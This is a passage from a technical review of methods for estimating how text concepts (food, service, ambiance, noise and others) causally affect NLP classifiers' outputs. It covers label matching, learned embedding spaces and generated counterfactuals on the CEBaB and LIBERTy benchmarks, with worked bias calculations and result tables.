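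Farahat's remedy is an audit, in which people label a random subsample. It avoids error rates by comparing estimates made with human and predicted labels on the same texts:

$$\hat\theta=\hat\theta^{\,\text{predicted}}_{\text{all}}+\left(\hat\theta^{\,\text{human}}_{\text{audit}}-\hat\theta^{\,\text{predicted}}_{\text{audit}}\right)$$

Suppose predicted labels give an effect of −0.30 on the whole pool. On the audited texts, predicted labels give −0.31 and human labels give −0.38, a difference of −0.07. Adding this difference to the whole-pool estimate gives a corrected effect of −0.37. Farahat applies this kind of correction to the averages within each cell before combining them into an effect. The correction remains valid when label errors are related to the outcome, because the audited difference includes the bias those errors cause.

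An audit for label matching must include texts that the classifier did not assign to the required cell, because the missed reviews are among them. A simple random sample may contain very few missed reviews, so Farahat samples separately from each cell and each predicted label, and weights the texts accordingly. This reduces precision. In the LinkedIn audit, one reading could stand for 300 postings, so a single human mistake could noticeably change the result. With 81 cells, an audit of 400 reviews would cover only about five per cell.

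*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends two software packages for related corrections, ppi_py for Python and dsl for R, but both are designed for regressions, not matching. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that needs no human-verified labels, only three or more imperfect labels for each text. CEBaB has four concept classifiers that could supply these labels, but all four learned from the same reviews and may share many of their errors.

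For a pool as small as CEBaB's, it may be easier to have people label every review. Abraham and colleagues paid workers $0.35 for every ten examples. At that rate, five labels for each of four aspects on 1,755 reviews would cost about $1,230 before platform fees, if each aspect counts as a separate example. An audit makes more sense for a pool of hundreds of thousands of texts.

Both approaches assume that the human labels are correct. In CEBaB, the workers failed to reach a majority on only 1.4% of the labels, but a majority can also be wrong. The auditors should not see the explained model's output, because it could influence their labels. In Farahat's study, a reader's labels tracked pay about three times as steeply when the reader could see the salaries, though the evidence for this difference was not conclusive. The audit also has to cover every concept used for matching. Farahat took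 the industry and experience level of each job as correct, but the concepts held fixed in label matching often have to be predicted. Correcting only the food labels would not remove the confounding from wrong service labels.

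## What if matched examples differ in unlabelled ways or come from a different population?

Two reviews can have the same four correct labels and still have little in common. One may be ten words about a taco stand and the other a full page about a tasting menu. A "negative" food label covers both soup that needed salt and fish that made the diner ill. The labels don't record length, style, cuisine or strength of feeling, but the explained model may respond to any of them. These differences bias an average effect only if they vary with the target concept.

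### When an unlabelled difference becomes a bias

In an invented example, a model lowers its probability of "positive" by 0.20 for any review of a chain restaurant. All the reviews below have the same service, ambiance and noise labels.

| Average output | Independent restaurant | Chain restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Good food | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Bad food | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The true effect of bad food is −0.40 for both kinds of restaurant. But matching a review of an independent restaurant to a review of a chain gives an estimate of 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, and matching a review of a chain to a review of an independent restaurant gives −0.20. Whether these errors cancel depends on how common chains are in each group.

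| Chains among good-food reviews | Chains among bad-food reviews | Mean output, good food | Mean output, bad food | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.76 | 0.24 | −0.52 |

The restaurant type only adds noise if the shares of chains are equal. If they differ, it adds a bias equal to the model's response to chains times the difference in shares, which here is −0.20 × 0.60 = −0.12. More queries or more matches per query would not reduce this bias.

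The shares could differ because chains serve worse food, in which case restaurant type is a hidden confounder. But an unlabelled feature can also vary because the target concept causes it. If disappointed diners write longer reviews, the extra length is arguably part of bad food's effect on a review. CEBaB's editors had instructions to keep everything else the same, so their edits will usually not include that extra length. The matched estimate would then differ from the reference, although neither is clearly wrong.

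Reviews with the same label can also differ in how strongly they express an opinion about the target concept. Suppose mild complaints about food lower a model's output by 0.20 and harsh ones by 0.60. If real diners write equal numbers of each, matching gives an average effect of −0.40. If three quarters of the editors' complaints are harsh, the edited texts give −0.50. The estimates differ because the mix of mild and harsh complaints differs, which the three-way label doesn't record. Abraham and colleagues released all five workers' votes for each label, and a researcher could use these as a rough measure of how clearly a review expresses its opinion.

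### Adjectives and politicians

*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved et al., 2021) illustrates hidden confounding with political journalism. Suppose a classifier predicts the sentiment of news articles, and a commentator uses harsher adjectives for politicians she dislikes. Her articles about them may then get more negative predictions even if the classifier responds only to the adjectives. Someone who compares predictions across politicians could wrongly conclude that the classifier is politically biased. Matching articles on their adjectives would fix this, but only if someone has labelled the adjectives.

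Feder and colleagues built four datasets to test explanation methods against known effects, and three of them include counterfactual texts. For gender and race, they built a mood-classification corpus and controlled how its texts were produced. For adjectives, they took 10,000 product and film reviews and deleted every word that a part-of-speech tagger marked as an adjective, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". They also planned to strengthen the correlation between a concept and the sentiment label by omitting some training reviews. This is a useful test of confounding because the researchers know how strong the correlation is and can still measure the true effect.

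They report that INLP, which removes a concept from a model's internal representation, tends to overestimate effects because it doesn't control for correlated concepts. Label matching works differently, but it would have the same problem if the correlated concept had no label.

The fourth dataset, on the topics of reviews, has no counterfactuals because no automatic method could delete a topic and leave the text grammatical. So there were no counterfactuals to compare against for a concept that affects much of a text's wording, and hidden confounding is hardest to rule out for such concepts. A list of keywords may not capture them either. Feder and colleagues expect that a classifier could still identify the politician an article discusses with the name deleted.

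### What MCCE found about unobserved concepts

*MCCE* analyses hidden concepts with a linear model. Suppose the explained model's output $y$ is exactly a weighted sum of the observed concepts $C_o$ and the unobserved concepts $C_u$, with weights $\beta_o$ and $\beta_u$. *MCCE* argues that the part of the output due to $C_u$ prevents an unbiased estimate of $\beta_o$. The standard formula for omitted variables shows when this happens. A least-squares regression on the observed concepts alone gives

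$$\hat\beta_o=\beta_o+(C_o^\top C_o)^{-1}C_o^\top C_u\,\beta_u$$

The second term is the bias. It is zero if the hidden concepts don't affect the output or are uncorrelated with the observed ones, the same two conditions as in the restaurant-chain example.

The proposed remedy is to add "pseudo-concepts" to the regression alongside the observed labels. To compute them, the method takes the hidden states $H$ of a language model that reads the review and removes everything the observed labels can predict linearly. This leaves $(I-P)H$, where $P$ is the projection onto the observed labels.

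This cannot remove the bias in the formula above. The pseudo-concepts are constructed to be uncorrelated with the observed labels, so adding them to a least-squares regression leaves $\hat\beta_o$ unchanged. They can capture the part of a hidden concept that is unrelated to the observed ones, but confounding comes from the related part.

The method still had lower errors than S-Learner on CEBaB, probably because pseudo-concepts help it predict the model's output for the query more accurately. *MCCE* estimates an effect by predicting the output for the changed labels and subtracting the model's actual output for the query, so any error in predicting the query's own output goes into the estimate. Reducing that error improves individual estimates but does not correct for confounding.

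The experiments hid one or two of CEBaB's four concepts at a time and averaged over all the possible choices. These are the L2 scores, where CPM is a network that Wu and colleagues trained on human-edited pairs:

| Explained model | Hidden concepts | Label matching | S-Learner | CPM | MCCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 1.52 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| BERT | 2 | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
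| RoBERTa | 1 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.48 | 1.30 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3 | 1 | 1.32 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3 | 2 | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

MCCE does about as well as CPM, although it needs no edited texts for training. It leads most clearly when one concept is hidden, for RoBERTa (0.95 against 0.99) and Llama-3 (0.78 against 0.81).

S-Learner gets worse when a second concept is hidden, but label matching does not change at all, even in its cosine and norm-difference scores for BERT and RoBERTa. Losing a label should have affected at least the norm difference, so the matching baseline may have used the same labels in both conditions. If so, these results don't measure how much hiding a concept harms label matching.

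We also can't compare the 1.52 with the 0.81 that matching scored for BERT in the original benchmark. The error of a matched estimate is the difference between two outputs, and two probability vectors can be at most $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart. An average of 1.52 must therefore be on another scale, probably that of the raw scores (logits) that a model computes before converting them to probabilities.

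### Empty and thin cells

Adding labels reduces hidden confounding but splits the pool into smaller cells. CEBaB's reduced training set has 1,755 texts, an average of about 22 for each of the 81 cells, but they are unevenly spread. Among texts with noise labels, 62% express no view on noise and only 14% praise it.

Abraham and colleagues' label counts can be used to roughly estimate cell sizes. If the four aspects were independent, the largest cell (good food, bad service, no view on ambiance or noise) would contain about 70 of the 1,755 texts. The smallest (praise for the noise level, a complaint about the ambiance, nothing on food or service) would contain about four. In a pool of about 730 texts, the size Gat and colleagues used, the smallest cell would have about a 23% chance of being empty. Real cells are probably more uneven, because opinions of different aspects tend to be correlated.

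When a cell is empty, the simplest response is to drop the query. This changes the estimated quantity if the effect differs between cells. Suppose bad food lowers the output by 0.40 for 80 common queries and by 0.10 for 20 unusual ones. The average effect over all 100 queries is −0.34, but if the unusual queries have no match and are dropped, the average becomes −0.40. Dropping queries can also make comparisons between methods unfair. Gat and colleagues note that label matching, unlike their other matching baselines, sometimes finds no match, so its score may cover fewer queries than the other baselines' scores.

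A researcher can work out how much the dropped queries could matter, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1. If the 20 dropped queries have an average output of 0.50, their average effect must lie between −0.50 and +0.50. The average effect for all 100 queries is then between −0.42 and −0.22. This range needs no assumptions about the missing matches, but it becomes too wide to be useful when many queries are dropped.

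The alternative is to relax the match. Suppose a query complains about the food and the noise, and no review in the pool praises the food, complains about the noise and agrees on the other two aspects. A researcher might accept a review that doesn't mention noise but meets the other conditions. The estimate would then include the effects of two changes. Changing food from negative to positive raises BERT's rating by 1.90 stars on average, and changing noise from negative to unknown raises it by 0.44, so the estimate would be about 2.34 if the effects add up. Relaxing the service label in the same way would be worse, since that change raises the rating by 0.89 stars.

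It therefore makes sense to relax the match on the concept that affects the model least. The researcher can also estimate the effect of noise in cells with more examples and subtract it. This assumes that noise has the same effect in sparser cells, and exact matching was supposed to avoid that kind of assumption.

### A pool from another population

Even a full cell can give biased estimates if its reviews come from another period, topic or source. Let $s$ be the combination of labels that a match must have. Let $\mu_P(s)$ be the model's mean output for texts with those labels in the pool, and $\mu_Q(s)$ the mean for texts with those labels in the population the queries come from. If matching is valid within the query population, $\mu_Q(s)$ is also the mean output for the missing counterfactuals. The query's own output cancels, so the bias in the average effect is

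$$\text{bias}=\sum_s \pi(s)\,\bigl[\mu_P(s)-\mu_Q(s)\bigr]$$

where $\pi(s)$ is the share of queries that need a match from cell $s$.

The formula depends on the model's outputs for texts within each cell, but not on how common each cell is in the pool. A pool with far more complaints than the query population does no harm if the complaints are of the same kind. For example, if a cell has a mean output of 0.15 in both populations, it doesn't matter whether it contains 5% or 50% of the pool. If the cell's mean in the pool is 0.10 instead, every estimate that uses this cell is too low by 0.05 on average.

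Texts from different sources can be similar in one feature and very different in another. In the reviews that Feder and colleagues collected, the median ratio of adjectives to other words is almost the same for books (0.135) and electronics (0.136). But the topic most typical of book reviews has an average weight of 0.311 in book reviews and 0.010 in electronics reviews. A researcher who compared only the adjective ratios would miss this difference.

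The placebo check compares the outputs of queries and pool texts with identical labels. If the outputs differ on average, the populations probably differ too. Subtracting this average shift can sometimes correct the estimate. Suppose matches with bad food give an effect of −0.45, while matches with the query's own labels give −0.05. The corrected estimate is −0.40, which is right if the shift is the same for reviews of good and bad food. If the shift is actually −0.08 for bad food, an error of −0.03 remains.

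CEBaB has a small shift of this kind. If the workers failed to agree on a label for any text in a group of related edits, Abraham and colleagues put the whole group in the training set. This made the test labels clearer, but it also left more ambiguous reviews in the matching pool than in the test set. If ambiguous reviews get more moderate outputs, the matches' outputs will tend to be more moderate than those of the edited texts they replace.

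### Does it help to put edited texts in the pool?

The benchmark also uses natural reviews to stand in for edited ones. Editors may express opinions more bluntly than diners do, or write about combinations of opinions that rarely occur in real reviews. Wu and colleagues ran label matching in two settings that give some evidence on how much these differences matter.

Their descriptions of the data imply that one pool had 1,755 "observational" texts and the other had all 11,728 training texts, including the edits, but they don't state this for the matching scores themselves. It is also slightly unclear whether all 1,755 are original reviews, because Abraham and colleagues describe a set of that size as one text sampled from each group of related texts, without saying that it is always the original. In both settings, the query couldn't be matched to its own edits, because related texts always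 stay in the same part of the dataset.

| Explained model | L2: without edits | L2: with edits | Cosine: without edits | Cosine: with edits | Norm diff.: without edits | Norm diff.: with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

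The gains are small but fairly consistent. They probably don't come from the size of the pool alone, because the expected error of one random draw doesn't depend on how many texts are in the cell, as long as there is at least one. But a larger pool has fewer empty cells, which may have helped. Adding the edits changed the scores for a random text, chosen without regard to labels, by at most 0.01.

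A small change in L2 can still reflect a bias large enough to matter for average effects. If we treat BERT's scores as root-mean-square errors, the difference between their squares is $0.81^2-0.79^2=0.032$, which a bias of about 0.18 would be enough to produce. That would be substantial, since the measured effects have an average length of roughly 0.8. But the calculation assumes that natural and edited texts vary equally within each cell, and a difference in their variation could explain the scores without any bias. Comparing the mean outputs of natural and edited texts in each cell would show whether there is a bias.

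### Matching tweets about different subjects

Gat and colleagues tested matching under a much larger shift. They used tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton, with human labels for whether the writer supports, opposes or is neutral towards the subject. The concepts to explain were the writer's age, gender and job. For 70% of the tweets, they assigned values to two of these three concepts at random and had GPT-4 rewrite the tweet to fit. They deliberately set up the assignment so that the concepts would correlate with the stance labels.

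GPT-4 also wrote the reference counterfactuals for 500 test tweets, such as a teenager's tweet about feminism rewritten as a farmer's. The matching pool had 2,250 tweets, but each query could be matched only with tweets on the other four subjects. A tweet about feminism might therefore be matched with one about climate change.

The researchers explained two classifiers. One had learned the original human stance labels, and the other had learned new labels that GPT-4 assigned after the rewriting. With one match per query, the scores were as follows:

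| Classifier trained on | Match | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | Label-matched | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Original labels | Random | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's labels | Label-matched | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4's labels | Random | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Matching on labels helps noticeably with the first classifier but hardly at all with the second. Gat and colleagues explain that the writer's characteristics have weaker effects on the second classifier, mainly because GPT-4 labelled 64.8% of tweets neutral, compared with 25.5% in the original data. When the true effects are small, differences between subjects can easily outweigh them.

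Gat and colleagues conclude that their main findings hold even under this shift. That is reasonable for the ranking of methods, but they didn't run the experiment with matches on the same subject, so it doesn't measure how much the shift itself reduces performance. Each subject has about 450 tweets in the pool, so a fair comparison would use 450 tweets on the query's subject in one run and 450 drawn from the other four in another, keeping the pools the same size.

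### Checks before trusting an estimate

A researcher can count the texts in each cell first, since this doesn't require access to the explained model. She should report how many queries have no match, how many rely on a cell with only a few texts, and for which labels she relaxed the matching requirement. If most of the unmatched queries share a feature, such as praise for the noise level, she should not describe the estimate as an average over all reviews.

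She can then compare the matches with the queries on unlabelled features that are easy to measure, such as length, punctuation or the restaurant details included with CEBaB. Statisticians usually divide the difference in means by the standard deviation, and a common rule of thumb is to look more closely at anything above 0.1. If matches average 62 words and queries average 50, with a standard deviation of 30, the standardized difference is 0.4. Whether this matters depends on how the model responds to length. If each extra word lowers the output by 0.002 within a cell, the imbalance adds about −0.024 to the estimated effect. That is minor for an effect of −0.40 but about half of an effect of −0.05.

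The target concept may have caused an imbalance between matched examples, so an imbalance isn't always an error. Good balance doesn't prove that the matching is valid, because it covers only the measured features.

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole estimate. In the restaurant-chain example, the bias was the model's response to the feature multiplied by the difference in how common the feature was. The table shows the same calculation for a hidden complaint that is more common among the matches than among the queries.

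| Hidden complaint lowers the output by | Extra share of matches needed to explain −0.40 | Extra share needed to explain −0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Impossible | 50 points |
| 0.25 | Impossible | 20 points |
| 0.50 | 80 points | 10 points |

Only an extreme confounder could account for the larger effect, but a fairly ordinary one could account for the smaller.

The labelled concepts help gauge how much an unlabelled concept could realistically bias the estimate. A researcher can leave the service label out of the matching and see how far the estimated effect of food moves. If it moves by 0.10, an unlabelled concept would have to be about as influential as service, and as closely related to food, to shift the estimate by the same amount.

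Sensitivity analysis is easier here than in medicine, where researchers can't give patients a hidden risk factor to measure its effect. A researcher who suspects that complaints about the bill are confounding the effect of food can add "The bill was far too high" to a few hundred reviews and run the model again. If the sentence lowers the output by 0.15, and she finds such complaints in 30% of matches but only 10% of queries, the bias is about −0.03. For features that nobody has thought of, she can only judge whether a confounder of the required strength, given in the table, is plausible.

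## Do closer matches or generated counterfactuals recover the effects better?

One way to reduce the unlabelled differences between a query and its match is to choose a text that resembles the query in more than its labels. Another is to have a language model rewrite the query. Gat and colleagues compared both approaches with label matching on CEBaB and found that generated texts recovered the effects far better than any kind of matching. Toker and colleagues ran a similar comparison on new data in 2026, and there the generated texts did worse than matching.

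### The nearest text with the new label

An encoder is a language model that turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar texts tend to get similar embeddings. Embedding-based matching uses them as follows:

1. Collect every text in the pool that has the new value of the target concept.
2. Compute embeddings for the query and for these candidates.
3. Choose the candidate whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the query's.
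4. Run the explained model on both texts and subtract.

When an encoder measures closeness, only the target concept needs a label. In the invented pool from earlier, the closest review with bad food might well be D, "Gorgeous view, awful fish, rude staff, deafening music," because it also describes seafood, attractive surroundings and rude staff. Label matching rejects D because of its complaint about noise. An encoder might give that difference little weight, and the estimate would then include an effect of noise.

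The result depends on which texts the encoder places close together. A general-purpose encoder responds strongly to a text's subject, while one trained to predict star ratings will tend to put reviews with the same rating close together. If the query has four stars, its nearest neighbour with bad food will then probably have about four stars too, because something else made up for the food. This makes the estimated effect too small, much as matching on the star rating itself would.

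### A space trained to find counterfactuals

Gat and colleagues trained an encoder specifically for matching. For each training review and each change of concept, they assembled four sets of texts. Their example starts from "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" and changes the service to positive.

| Set | Example | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." | Only the service changed |
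| Valid matches | "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." | A different review with the right labels |
| Wrong edits | "Excellent lobster and rude waiter." | The ambiance changed instead |
| Invalid matches | "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food." | A different review with the wrong labels |

ChatGPT wrote the texts in the first and third sets, with up to ten counterfactuals for each review. Concept classifiers sorted the real reviews into the other two sets and removed any counterfactual in which a concept that should have stayed fixed had changed.

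Training then adjusts the encoder so that similarity to the query falls in the order of the table. It does this with a contrastive loss, which compares a text that should be closer with one that should be further away. If their similarities to the query are $s_+$ and $s_-$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+e^{s_-/\tau}}$$

with $\tau=0.1$. Similarities of 0.8 and 0.7 give a loss of 0.31, equal similarities give 0.69, and the wrong order (0.7 and 0.8) gives 1.31. The full objective adds up six such terms, one for each pair of sets. Wrong edits rank above invalid matches because they at least keep the query's style. Each target concept needs its own encoder, but once trained, it can supply matches for any explained model without further calls to ChatGPT.

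### Results on CEBaB

The generated counterfactuals came from ChatGPT with instructions only, ChatGPT with three examples of human edits in the prompt, and T5, a much smaller language model trained on CEBaB's human-edited pairs. The instructions specified which concept to change and which to keep fixed.

Gat and colleagues used all of these methods to explain five models: DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and two sizes of Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters). Each of the four concepts has three values and therefore six possible changes, which gives 24 interventions. The scores below are averages over the interventions, the five models and the three distances. $K$ is the number of substitute texts averaged for each query.

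| Substitute text | $K=1$ | $K=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Generated by ChatGPT, with examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Generated by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Nearest in the learned space | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Label-matched | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Nearest by pretrained RoBERTa | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Nearest by a general sentence encoder | 0.59 | 0.51 |
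| Nearest by an encoder trained on star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random, with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Matched on propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Generated counterfactuals clearly recover the effects best. For BERT at $K=1$, their L2 scores are between 0.42 and 0.47, compared with 0.70 for the learned space and 0.81 for label matching. An estimate of no change would have scored roughly 0.8 for BERT in the original benchmark, so generated counterfactuals are the first substitute to do much better than estimating no change.

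Label matching, which checks four labels, does about as well as the two general encoders, which search for the most similar text. The learned space does some of both and is better than either. The encoder trained on star ratings is no better than a random choice at $K=1$. It also has the worst cosine distance of all the methods for every explained model, as expected if its estimates are too close to zero.

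Label matching beat the random text on cosine distance for all five models, whereas Wu and colleagues found the reverse in their control. The two tests are not directly comparable because here the random text had to have the new value of the target concept, and the scores give rare and common interventions equal weight.

### What averaging and the pool contribute

Using ten substitutes instead of one lowered the error of every method, by 18% for random texts, 16% for label matching, 12% for the learned space and between 7% and 14% for generated texts. Generated rewrites of one review resemble each other, so there is less random variation to remove. In two comparisons, the number of substitutes mattered more than the matching method. Ten random reviews with the new concept value had a lower error (0.54) than one label-matched review (0.58), and ten label-matched reviews (0.49) had a lower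 error than one from the learned space (0.52).

With a similarity search, adding matches eventually increases the error because each new match resembles the query less than the one before. For DistilBERT, Gat and colleagues found that the L2 error of matching in the learned space was lowest at about 20 matches and returned to its single-match level at about 100. They tested this only for interventions with more than 250 candidates. Label-matched reviews aren't ranked by similarity, but their number is limited. An average cell in this pool had nine reviews, so many queries can't have had ten exact matches.

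The pool is a bigger limitation. When the researchers added the human-edited counterfactuals to it, the learned space's error at $K=1$ fell from 0.52 to 0.09. Those edited texts are also the reference, so finding the right one gives an error of exactly zero. The researchers take the drop as a sign that the method could outperform generation, but it shows that the encoder can recognise a counterfactual when the pool contains one, and an ordinary pool of reviews doesn't.

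The researchers also ran ablations, retraining the encoder without some of its components, and the results lead to a similar conclusion. With the ordinary pool, every version had an average L2 of 0.65 to 0.67, including one trained without generated texts (0.66). The components made a difference only when the pool contained edited texts. After the researchers added wrong edits to the pool, the full version had an L2 of 0.70, compared with 0.83 for a version trained without wrong edits. So for a pool of natural reviews, most of the benefit is available without a large language model. Human concept labels weren't essential either, since labels predicted by ChatGPT gave the same L2 of 0.65.

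### Is matching really 1,000 times faster?

Gat and colleagues say that matching in the learned space is up to 1,000 times faster than generation when explaining 100 queries at once.

| Method | One query (seconds) | 100 queries (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned space | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Label matching | 0.86 | 1.95 |
| T5 | 0.84 | 84 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 2.45 | 245 |

For one query, label matching takes as long as T5, because three classifiers must first label the query. For 100 queries, it is about 125 times faster than ChatGPT. The generation times for 100 queries are 100 times those for one, which is accurate only if the rewrites run one after another. Sending the requests in parallel would remove much of the difference in waiting time, but it would not lower the cost per rewrite.

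### Does the CEBaB test favour generation?

Generated and human-edited counterfactuals are both edits of the same text and keep most of its wording. Toker and colleagues object that imitating human editors improves scores on CEBaB, which would give generation an advantage. T5's lead supports this objection to some extent, because T5 is much smaller than ChatGPT but was trained on human edits. Including examples of human edits also improved ChatGPT's score slightly.

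But imitation can't be the whole explanation. ChatGPT without examples wasn't shown the editors' style, and it still did better than the best matching method, scoring 0.32 against 0.52. The individual effect is supposed to hold the writing fixed, and a light rewrite does that much better than another person's review. It is harder to say whether generation would still do better if the reference texts didn't come from an editor.

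### How LIBERTy makes its reference texts

LIBERTy, the benchmark by Toker and colleagues, starts from a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that gives each concept a value based on its causes and a random noise term. One of its three datasets consists of invented interviews with nurses, and the equation for a nurse's department is

$$D=\mathrm{round}(0.5\,G+0.4\,R+0.4+\varepsilon_D)$$

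limited to the range 0 to 3. $G$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, $R$ is a code from 0 to 3 for race, and $\varepsilon_D$ is the noise. The departments are family practice (0), intensive care (1), psychiatry (2) and emergency (3).

For a male nurse with $R=0$ and $\varepsilon_D=0.8$, the formula gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. To find the counterfactual, the researchers keep the noise at 0.8 and change $G$ to 0, which gives 1.2. This rounds to 1, so the same person as a woman works in intensive care. They update any concept that depends on gender or department in the same way. GPT-4o then writes a new interview from the updated values, using the same persona and template.

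If the noise had been 1.3, the nurse would have worked in psychiatry either way. Nothing in the original interview distinguishes the two cases, so no explanation method can determine which counterfactual applies. Even a perfect method would have some error on this benchmark, as it would on CEBaB, though for a different reason.

The reference texts also vary in incidental ways. In one published example, the nurse is called James in the original but has no name in the counterfactual, and the opening small talk is different. GPT-4o writes each interview from scratch, so a changed input can alter wording unrelated to the concept. The human evaluation was still mostly favourable, with annotators giving the counterfactuals an average of 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly they came from the same person in a parallel world.

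### Datasets, models and scores

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | Post in a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | Applicant's personal statement | One of three grades | 998 | 313 |

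Toker and colleagues explained five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on each task, and used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-4o without training them on the tasks. None is a recent model by the standards of late 2026.

The comparison covers five matching methods, each averaging three matches. Three use embeddings, one from a general sentence encoder, one from pretrained DeBERTa, and one from DeBERTa trained on the outcome, such as the applicant's grade. The fourth matches on predicted labels and accepts one wrong label if there is no exact match. The fifth, ConVecs, compares the concept classifiers' probabilities instead of their final labels, so a text that is 55% likely to have the right label counts as a partial match.

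The error distance is the mean of the three usual distances. The second score applies order-faithfulness to individual texts, checking whether a method correctly orders the effects of two changes to the same text. Suppose one change alters a model's three probabilities by (−0.3, +0.1, +0.2) and another alters them by (−0.1, 0, +0.1). The first minus the second is (−0.2, +0.1, +0.1). If the method's estimates differ by (−0.3, +0.4, −0.1), two of the three signs are right and the score is 0.67.

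This second score removes the advantage that the shared term $q$, the query's output, gave unrelated texts on cosine distance. When we subtract one estimated effect from another, $q$ cancels:

$$\bigl[N(m_1)-q\bigr]-\bigl[N(m_2)-q\bigr]=N(m_1)-N(m_2)$$

Two randomly chosen texts should therefore score about 0.5, unless the model often gives identical outputs.

### Where label matching ranked

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Error: violence | Error: disease | Error: CVs |
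|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on the outcome | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| ConVecs | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Label matching | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| General sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Pretrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Generated by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Label matching came third, almost level with ConVecs. It had a lower error than generation in 13 of the 15 combinations of dataset and model, all except Llama and GPT-4o on CVs. Its advantage over the general encoders comes from the trained models. For Llama, both general encoders did better than label matching on all three datasets.

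Toker and colleagues note that their result for generation is the reverse of the one on CEBaB. They say their ranking of matching methods agrees with the CEBaB ranking, but it does so only partly. Label matching does at least as well as the general encoders in both studies, but the encoder trained on the outcome did about as well as a random text on CEBaB and ranks first in their study. They did not test the learned space of Gat and colleagues, which was the best matching method on CEBaB. They also did not include a random text for comparison, so it is hard to say how good an error of 0.45 is.

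Label matching may have done well given how few texts it had to choose from. The seven concepts in the nurse interviews have 3,456 possible combinations, but the pool apparently contained only 500 texts, so exact matches must have been rare and many "label matches" probably differed in one label.

Label matching also matched on mediators, so it estimated direct effects, whereas the references contain total effects. For the male psychiatric nurse, it searches for a woman in psychiatry, but the reference text describes a woman in intensive care. Leaving mediators out of the match would also have made the cells larger, but none of the five methods leaves them out.

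### Why did generation fall behind?

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the source of the reference texts. Gemini edits a text according to general assumptions about the world, but the references follow the benchmark's equations. In the department equation, for example, a higher race code makes work in an emergency department more likely. Gemini has no access to that equation, while the texts in the matching pool come from the same equations as the references.

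This is a fair point about generation, since a real population can also have patterns that a language model hasn't learned. But it means LIBERTy gives matching an advantage similar to the one CEBaB gives generation. It also can't fully explain the result, because label matching ignores some of the same equations by holding mediators fixed.

Other features of the test put generation at a disadvantage:

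- The researchers averaged three matches, but seem to have used only one rewrite for each query. On CEBaB, averaging ten rewrites reduced the error by 7% to 14%.
- They say that they used the best of four prompts, one that lists the mediators and fixes the confounders. In their own results, it scored 0.57 on CVs with the three trained models, while another prompt scored 0.54.
- Some of the order-faithfulness scores are strange. For Llama on medical posts, generated texts scored 0.10, far below the 0.5 expected from random signs. Exact ties between two outputs might explain this, if the score counts a tie as a wrong sign.

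The prompt makes little difference to the ranking. For the same three models on CVs, label matching scored 0.40, well ahead of even the better prompt. Averaging might have closed part of the gap but probably not all of it, particularly on the medical posts. Generation's large lead on CEBaB therefore does not extend to longer texts with more complicated relationships between concepts, but LIBERTy doesn't establish that matching is better in general.

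### The surprising success of the encoder trained on the outcome

If the winning method's encoder puts texts with the same outcome close together, the nearest text with the new concept value should get nearly the same output as the query, and the estimated effect should be close to zero. The CEBaB scores are consistent with this. On LIBERTy, however, the true effects are often large, so estimates near zero would have scored badly. For example, changing a nurse's gender alters DeBERTa's three probabilities by a total of 1.19 out of a possible 2, yet the method's error for DeBERTa on the interviews was only 0.11.

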